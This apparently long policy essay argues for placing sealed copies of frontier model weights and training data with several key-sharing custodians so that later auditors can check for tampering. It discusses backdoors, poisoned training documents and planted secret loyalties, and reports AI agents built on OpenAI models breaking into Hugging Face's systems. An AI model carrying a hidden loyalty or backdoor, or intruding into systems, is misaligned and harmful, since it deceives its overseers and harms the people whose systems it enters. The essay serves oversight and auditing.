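A national laboratory such as Los Alamos has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades, which is better evidence that it will last than any AI organisation can offer. But the laboratory might also have its own uses for the copies. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for government scientists.

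Courts already keep evidence for people who distrust one another, but they rely on others to handle large AI files. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, its lawyers had to search the training data on machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased much of the lawyers' work from one machine, apparently by accident. A court or notary would be better suited to holding something that fits on a sheet of paper, such as a hash or one share of an encryption key.

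Splitting the key among several custodians protects against pressure as well as theft. Suppose that five custodians each hold a share, that any three can rebuild the key, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to somebody who wants the copy opened improperly. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single custodian. This assumes that nobody can put pressure on several of them at once. A government that could give orders to three of the five could open the copy whenever it liked, so no government should have power over more than two. Two custodians can't open the copy by themselves, and they can't stop the other three from opening it.

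### How a custodian could fail

A custodian that depends on a developer's money or favours may hesitate to act against that developer. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for use. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because the experts' careers will probably have crossed.

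Commercial firms can have larger conflicts of interest. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside the company. According to NPR, Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and the two companies didn't address the potential conflict in their press releases. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar problem with the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid it about as much for other services as for auditing. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents in 2001, and by the end of 2002 the firm had all but closed.

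A custodian can also lose its independence if a developer buys it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire reportedly declined. If Goodfire had held a deposit from OpenAI and accepted, OpenAI would have gained control of the outside copy of its own model. A deposit agreement should therefore require the transfer of the files or key share to a named successor if the custodian changes ownership or closes.

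Developers worry about leaks to rivals. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators included having company employees watch them work and barring them from working at two developers at once. A custodian that served the whole industry couldn't follow the second rule, but its staff wouldn't need to read the files.

A dishonest custodian might alter a copy to support a false accusation. For example, it could add 50 poisoned documents to the stored training data and then claim to have discovered them. The developer can disprove the claim if both sides signed a list of the files' hashes on the day of the deposit. Hashes don't help if the accusation rests on a misinterpretation of genuine files. The developer then needs a second team to repeat the work quickly, since a rumour that its model has a secret loyalty could ruin a share offering.

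Finally, the custodian might use the model for its own purposes. A small research group could save a lot in fees by running a leading model on its own computers, and an intelligence agency could remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking. A split key makes it hard for one custodian to do this alone, and requiring representatives of two other custodians to attend whenever the copy is opened would help prevent misuse once it is open.

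### Keeping the custodian and the auditor apart

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the custodian doesn't also do the audits. Auditors need to retrain the model and alter its activations, and they can easily lose track of which version is the original. A separate custodian can lend them a working copy and keep the original sealed. If the auditors accuse the developer of wrongdoing, a second team can get the same files from the custodian, who has no stake in the first result.

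Separating custody from testing also weakens the developer's influence over the auditors. An evaluator has to stay on good terms with a company to be allowed to test its next model, so the company could offer that access in return for silence about the previous one. A custodian that never tests new models has no such access to lose. It also doesn't have to choose an auditor in advance, which helps because the best team for a re-audit in 2031 may not exist yet.

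The main drawback is that a custodian with no expertise in AI wouldn't notice if it had received the wrong files, so an auditor would still have to check them on the day of the deposit. Using two organisations also costs more and takes longer. For a small developer with a modest model, one trusted evaluator that keeps an encrypted copy may be enough.

### Should a government hold the copy?

Governments have considerable advantages as custodians. A developer can't buy or bankrupt a government institute, and a state can prosecute people who leak or destroy the files. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to outside evaluators, but they would find that much harder with a government.

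The case against state custody is that it could give too much power to whoever runs the state. In Forethought's coup report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat access by one actor alone as the most dangerous case. A head of state with sole access to a very capable model could use it to plan, persuade and hack in ways that no opponent could match. Copies deposited to help expose a power grab by someone at a company might then help a head of state carry one out. The state might also have tampered with the model itself. Intelligence agencies are among the organisations best able to plant a secret loyalty in a model, and an agency that had done so would be unlikely to search hard for it.

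That argument also counts against leaving the developer with the only copy. Giving the government a copy would end the developer's monopoly, but it would be a poor remedy if the government and the developer were cooperating and neither courts nor legislators had any say. Old weights would add less to a government's power than new ones, but the government could run them without the developer seeing what it did.

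The sensible compromise is to use a government's security without letting it open the copy. The government could keep the encrypted disks in a military-grade vault while bodies outside its control held at least three of the five key shares. A second set of disks should be kept elsewhere, in case the government refused to hand over its own. At least one share should go to another country, because foreign customers would have little reason to trust a deposit that only Americans could open.

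### What developers allow in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

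Mother Jones adds that the three researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. If they had been able to keep the transcripts, they could have checked the agents' work by hand over the following months.

METR had a weak legal position when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that it had used the model remotely under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it said it had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

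After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood edited their report's tone and emphasis in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, Reuters reported. They also said they had been influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. If outsiders held a copy, auditors would have less reason to fear that developers wouldn't invite them back after an unwelcome report.

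In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

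The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If it counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom than Amodei described. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

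On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, "including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data". The next table summarises their tasks and one limit on each.

| Assessor | Main task | A limit |
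|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed |
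| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with OpenAI involving six people from Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query checkpoints from partway through training and see relevant code and datasets. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

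Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks on site using devices that OpenAI provides. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish a record of the access it requested and received.

Critics objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo had itself argued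 in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development.

Even access equivalent to an employee's would end when the evaluators left the building. Transluce's list of terms mentions no right to keep weights or training data, and press accounts of the other three agreements report none. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators such as Faculty could see. Developers would probably resist letting evaluators keep copies, since they already worry about what evaluators might remember and tell a rival.

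The evaluators could still ask for much less. While on site, Apollo could record the hashes of the checkpoints and datasets it examined and take the list away for a later auditor.

A lasting copy would also help Apollo work within one of the stranger terms. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that somebody had altered a grader to favour one company, auditors might be able to establish this from the stored grader and weights, even if OpenAI refused to confirm it.

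### Where a deposit falls on the existing scales

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to today's better outside evaluations. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. AAL-3 requires stronger evidence than AAL-2, and AAL-4 requires continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

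A deposit would be most valuable at AAL-3 and AAL-4, because a deceptive company can't revise files it no longer controls. A deposit alone wouldn't be enough for AAL-4, because a stored copy can't show what the company is running now.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scale, with three levels of access. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 is grey-box access, which reveals part of the model's workings, with substantial information. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper treats the time available separately.

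A deposit of weights, data and training records would give auditors AL3 and extend their time from weeks to years. But a developer could also grant AL3 on its own premises and delete everything a month after the auditors left. Anyone using these levels to compare developers should therefore also ask who will have the files after the audit.

### What the agreement has to settle

The developer should be able to request a re-audit but not to veto one, since a developer that had tampered with its model would veto any re-audit likely to reveal it. An auditor with a new technique, a government agency, or a customer with a suspicious saved conversation could apply for a re-audit to a small panel chosen jointly by the custodians and the developer. The panel would have to decide by a deadline. It should accept only requests about tampering, because developers would refuse to deposit anything if rivals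 or copyright lawyers could search the files for other purposes.

Employees should be able to apply in confidence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI fired three safety researchers before its November announcement, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. Whether or not the company was justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to approach an evaluator.

The developer should pay for storage in advance, so it can't threaten to stop paying. If custody costs $2 million a year for ten years, about $17 million paid on the day of the deposit would cover it, assuming the custodians earn 3 per cent a year on the money. Re-audits are harder to fund fairly, because auditors have a reason to overlook problems if the developer pays them, and to overstate problems if they are paid only for discoveries. A shared fund would avoid both risks if all the large developers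 contributed and the panel chose the auditors and paid them the same fee whatever they found.

The fee should also cover enough time to examine the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before release, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. The agreement for a re-audit can easily allow months.

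Apollo's and Transluce's publication terms are a reasonable starting point. The developer could request redactions of trade secrets but not of unfavourable findings, and the auditors could state how the redactions affected their conclusions. Somebody outside the company should settle disagreements within a fixed time. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious mistake in a deposit agreement, because a conspirator might tamper with those models first. Auditors should at least be free to announce that they found such a model had been compromised. They should also publish the tests that found nothing, so that later auditors know which methods to improve.

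If auditors report a compromise, the developer should get their evidence and have perhaps 30 days to respond while a second team checks the finding. Somebody independent then has to decide who is right. Transluce can take its disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. The committee has some power in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, saying that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But the campaign also sees signs that the non-profit may not be independent enough. Arbitrators with no connection to the company would be more credible when its own leaders are accused.

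The agreement also needs an end date. Ten years, as in Olympic sport, would be a reasonable default, with an extension if descendants of the model are still in use or an investigation is under way. Custodians could delete private conversations in the training data sooner, once auditors had searched them with the methods available. If rebuilding the encryption key takes three of five shares, the custodians can make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying any three, without having to track down every disk. Because destroying shares can end access to every copy, the agreement should require any custodian to give the others and the public several months' notice before destroying its share, to leave time for a last re-audit.

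## Does the law allow it, or require it?

No law so far appears to require developers to deposit a model's weights or training data with an outsider, and none seems to forbid it outright. Training data causes most of the legal trouble because it contains other people's personal details and copyrighted work, and because a court can order a developer to destroy material it obtained unlawfully. The strongest duties to preserve material come from lawsuits and last only until the lawsuit ends.

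### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including what they wrote on public websites. Its storage-limitation rule allows an organisation to keep such information in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule sets no fixed period, so a developer that wanted a ten-year deposit would have to justify that length, and the possibility that someone will invent a better test is a rather open-ended reason. The rule allows longer storage for scientific research and for archiving in the public interest, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes. A university that re-audits old models could probably claim to be doing research, but a commercial auditor checking one company's product would have a weaker claim.

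The developer also needs a legal basis for passing the data to an auditor or custodian. It can't get consent from everyone whose forum posts are in the data, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, it must have a genuine interest, the transfer must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

Finding out whether someone sabotaged a widely used model should pass the first test. The second is harder to pass, because a regulator could ask why the auditors don't search the data on the developer's own computers, as OpenMined's software already allows. The best answer is that the people who control those computers may be the saboteurs. Encryption would help with the third test, because nobody could read the data until there was a reason to open the deposit. Information about health, religion or political opinions needs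 a further justification, and a developer may struggle to find one for every medical anecdote in training data taken from the web.

The contract must define the custodian's role under the GDPR carefully. A controller decides why and how to use data, while a processor handles data on a controller's instructions. If the custodian is only a processor, the developer can instruct it to delete the data, so an executive with something to hide could lawfully have the outside copy destroyed. The custodian should therefore be a controller in its own right, although it would then have to handle requests from the public itself.

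The GDPR may apply to the weights as well. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting somebody's personal data from it is insignificant. Since models memorise some of their training data, a custodian would be wise to assume that the GDPR covers the weights.

### Copyright, and orders to destroy

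Depositing the training data means making another complete copy of a great many books and articles. In the United States, the developer would have to argue that this is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market. No court seems to have ruled on a copy made for an audit. The purpose would favour the developer, since the auditors would use the copy to look for tampering rather than to read the works. The market effect would too, since a sealed archive doesn't replace sales. Copying whole works counts against the developer, though courts sometimes accept it when the purpose requires it.

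Where the developer got the books also matters. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, Judge William Alsup held that AI developers could train on books they had bought. But JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the pirated copies: "creating a permanent, general-purpose library was not itself a fair use". A deposit with one purpose and an end date is neither permanent nor general-purpose, but a good purpose still might not excuse an extra copy of a pirated book.

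European law again favours universities. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations make copies for computer analysis and keep them so that others can verify the results. Everyone else may keep copies only as long as the analysis requires, and only if the copyright owner hasn't opted out.

The authors and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic must destroy all the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with "any copies that originate from the torrented copies". It has 30 days from final judgment to do this and must certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. It can keep the books it scanned. The court entered judgment on 20 July 2026, which would put the deadline at 19 August. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion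 Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that the duty is subject to legal preservation obligations, so an order in another case could delay the destruction. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the settlement.

If Anthropic had placed these files with a custodian, that copy would also "originate from the torrented copies", and Anthropic would have to get it destroyed. If the key to the archive were split, Anthropic couldn't open it alone to remove the books. The auditors might not lose much, because Anthropic has stated that none of the files were in the training data of any language model it released commercially, but nobody can use the files to check that statement once they are destroyed. It would help if somebody first hashed each book's text in the form a model would have learned from and gave the hashes to the auditors.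 They could then look for the same hashes in a deposited training set without keeping the pirated books.

One author objected that a class action settlement with Anthropic should also make the company delete AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected this as beyond the settlement's scope. American regulators have secured such deletions before. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to delete models it had developed with users' photos. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to tell third parties to delete images from its facial-recognition system and any algorithms built with them. A similar order about a language model could cover a copy held by a custodian. European regulators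 can also order a developer to erase a model, according to the European Data Protection Board.

In its copyright suit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* has asked for the company's models to be destroyed. American copyright law gives judges some discretion. They can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and can impound them while a case is running. A judge could perhaps order the developer to stop using a model but let custodians keep a sealed copy, which would deny the developer the benefit of the infringement while preserving the evidence for the public. A deposit agreement should at least require the custodians to ask for such an arrangement, or for time to do a last re-audit, before they comply with an order to destroy a model.

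### Sending copies abroad

Giving a share of the key to a custodian in another country may be subject to export rules. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 a year later suggests it might still restrict a particular model at short notice. If the government controls a technology, showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, so the auditors' nationalities would matter as well as the custodian's location.

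Under the general US export regulations, sending an unclassified file abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a recognised standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and doesn't store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. Handing over a key can require the same permission as handing over the file. A foreign custodian with one share of a split key can't decrypt the file alone, so it ought to be in a safer legal position than one with the whole key, but a developer should ask the Commerce Department before relying on that. The GDPR also restricts moving personal data out of Europe, so an American custodian would need approved contract terms or another recognised safeguard to hold it.

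### When a court orders a developer to keep data

In the United States, each side must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise a side that loses that evidence. The best-known AI example comes from the litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, which *The New York Times* began in late 2023. The dispute over preservation concerned output logs, the records of ChatGPT's conversations with users.

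In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it had taken any such steps or would do so without an order. Judge Wang then ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

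OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

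The order lasted about four and a half months. In October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty as of 26 September (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside, but not logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The document gives no reason for this exception, though all these places have the GDPR or a similar law. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

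Outsiders saw some of the logs after Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she relied on two safeguards, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting what recipients can do with the material. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and in March Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Custodians could use the same safeguards when they let auditors search private conversations.

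In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The *News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions Against OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company made billions of conversations impossible to search by deleting or compressing them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that a lawyer for some of the newspapers also accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data. These are one side's allegations, but they are a good reason for a deposit agreement to specify the file format, since a developer could otherwise hand over everything it promised in a form that nobody can search.

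In the same case, OpenAI told the plaintiffs that it had deleted a collection of pirated training material, and they sought its messages with its lawyers about why. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Stein thought the messages might be privileged but said "it's not a good look" that the company had wavered in its position. An auditor couldn't use the messages to work out which documents taught a model a particular behaviour.

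A preservation order is a poor substitute for a deposit with auditors. Wang's order covered conversations, not weights or training data. The material stays with the developer, and only the other side's lawyers and experts get to examine it. They want to prove infringement and have no reason to look for a backdoor.

Lawsuits could also make developers less willing to create a deposit. The agreement can limit re-audits to questions about tampering, but a contract between a developer and a custodian doesn't bind a court. If copyright lawyers learned that five organisations jointly held a complete, well-organised copy of a company's training data, they would probably subpoena it. The custodians could ask the judge to confine any search to a secure room, but they couldn't promise the developer that the judge would agree.

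### What AI laws make developers keep

Most recent AI laws require developers to keep documents about their models, and some let outsiders examine the models. None appears to require anyone to preserve the models or their training data.

| Law or code | What the developer has to keep | For how long | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Up-to-date technical documentation | Ten years after release, in the case of a non-EU developer's European representative | The European Commission can request access to the model |
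| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Documentation, including old versions | Ten years after release | Evaluators get "appropriate" access |
| Illinois SB 315 | The unredacted audit report | While the developer deploys a frontier model, plus five years | Auditors see what they need, under the developer's security rules |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of safety documents it has published with redactions | Five years | No audit required |

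The EU's rules give outsiders the most access. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. These powers could be very useful in a 2031 re-audit if the developer still had the model. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is vaguer. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. They match white-box access only to the last of these, so on their reading a developer could satisfy the Code with much less than white-box access. They also think it is important that evaluators keep access to the same model after newer versions replace it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the tests.

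Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" but lets the developer forbid them to take notes or to copy, keep or remove anything. DLA Piper (2026) describes the signed Act in similar terms, with auditors bound by the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. An auditor could therefore complete every annual audit under this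 law without the right to take a file away. DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

Under the engrossed text, developers would have to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. A change that gave the model a secret loyalty, and so slanted a minister's briefings for two years, would not qualify under that heading.

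California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them, until five years after they stopped deploying the model. It would not have required them to keep the model itself, which others would need to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

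Two more California bills concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither would have made a developer keep a model. At the federal level, DLA Piper reports that independent audits are under consideration in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which leaves the storage of old models up to each company.

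A developer could therefore comply with all these rules and still delete a model the day it was retired, unless a lawsuit or contract prevented this. An auditor in 2031 might read in the surviving documents that the model was trained on filtered web text and that the developer's 2026 tests found no backdoors. But the auditor couldn't run a better test or search the training text for 250 poisoned pages. The documents would be useful mainly for exposing a lie if the weights or data turned up elsewhere.

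### A request for erasure

Suppose a nurse in Lyon learns in 2029 that the training data of a 2026 model included a forum post in which she described her depression under her own name. The developer no longer has the data, but five custodians hold a sealed deposit that any three of them can open. She asks them to erase the post.

They have a month to respond, or three if the request is complicated. A single custodian might argue that it holds no personal data because it can't read the encrypted files. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another. But these custodians can rebuild the key together, so the argument would probably fail.

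They then have to find the post, preferably without decrypting everyone else's data. If the deposit includes a hash of every document, they can look for a match, provided the text she sends is identical to the stored version.

The GDPR lets them refuse in some circumstances:

- A law requires them to keep the data. No current law requires a deposit, though one that did would largely settle the matter.
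- They need the data for a legal claim. This would cover a lawsuit over the model, but not the bare possibility that somebody might sue one day.
- They keep the data for research, and erasure would seriously impair it. Losing one post out of 10 billion documents would hardly impair anything.

They can keep the post while they consider her objection, as long as nobody uses it, which is easy to ensure with a sealed archive. They should then erase it unless it is relevant to an investigation. If they refuse, she can complain to the French regulator or go to court.

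Erasing the post is simple if the developer encrypted each document as a separate record, because the custodians can wipe that record without opening the rest. It is harder on the write-once disks that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Each record on those disks would need its own key, which the custodians could destroy instead of wiping the record.

If the developer made one hash for the entire deposited dataset, removing a single post changes it, and the custodians can no longer prove that the other documents are original. If the developer made a signed list with a separate hash for each document, the custodians can delete the post and leave its hash on the list. The other documents still match their hashes, and the leftover hash shows where the post was removed.

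The leftover hash is also a privacy problem, because anyone with a copy of the post could use the hash to confirm that the post was in the data. The developer can prevent this by combining each document's hash with a different random number and hashing the result. The custodians keep the random numbers, and destroy the one for the nurse's post when they destroy the post. To check whether a suspicious web page is in the data, the custodians would have to try the page's hash with each of the 10 billion numbers, which an ordinary computer could do in an hour or so.

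One erasure does almost no harm to the deposit's value as evidence. If 250 of the 10 billion documents are poisoned, the chance that a randomly chosen post is one of them is 1 in 40 million. Many erasures would do more damage, because auditors can't exactly repeat a stretch of training if any document in it is missing. Suppose that there are 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, and that 1,000 people each have one document erased. The chance that a particular stretch loses nothing is

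(1 − 1 ÷ 1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

so auditors could exactly repeat only about 37 per cent of the stretches. After 10,000 erasures, they could repeat practically none. The looser method of Choi and colleagues should still work, since a few missing documents among 10 million would barely affect the result.

An attacker who had planted poisoned posts under real people's names could also abuse the right to erasure, by persuading those people to request deletion or by impersonating them. The custodians should check each requester's identity and look for clusters of requests about posts from the same website or week. If they found good evidence of poisoning, they might have grounds to keep the posts for a legal claim. They should also log the date and reason for each erasure, without the content. Otherwise a developer that had left incriminating documents out of the deposit could claim that the gaps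 resulted from privacy requests.

If the model has memorised the nurse's post, deleting the post from the training data would not remove it from the weights. The custodians could argue that nobody can extract the post while the weights stay encrypted, and require auditors to filter it out of anything they publish. If a regulator rejected this and ordered the custodians to remove the post from the weights, they would have to retrain or edit the model. Either change would alter its hash, and the result would no longer be the model that people used in 2026.
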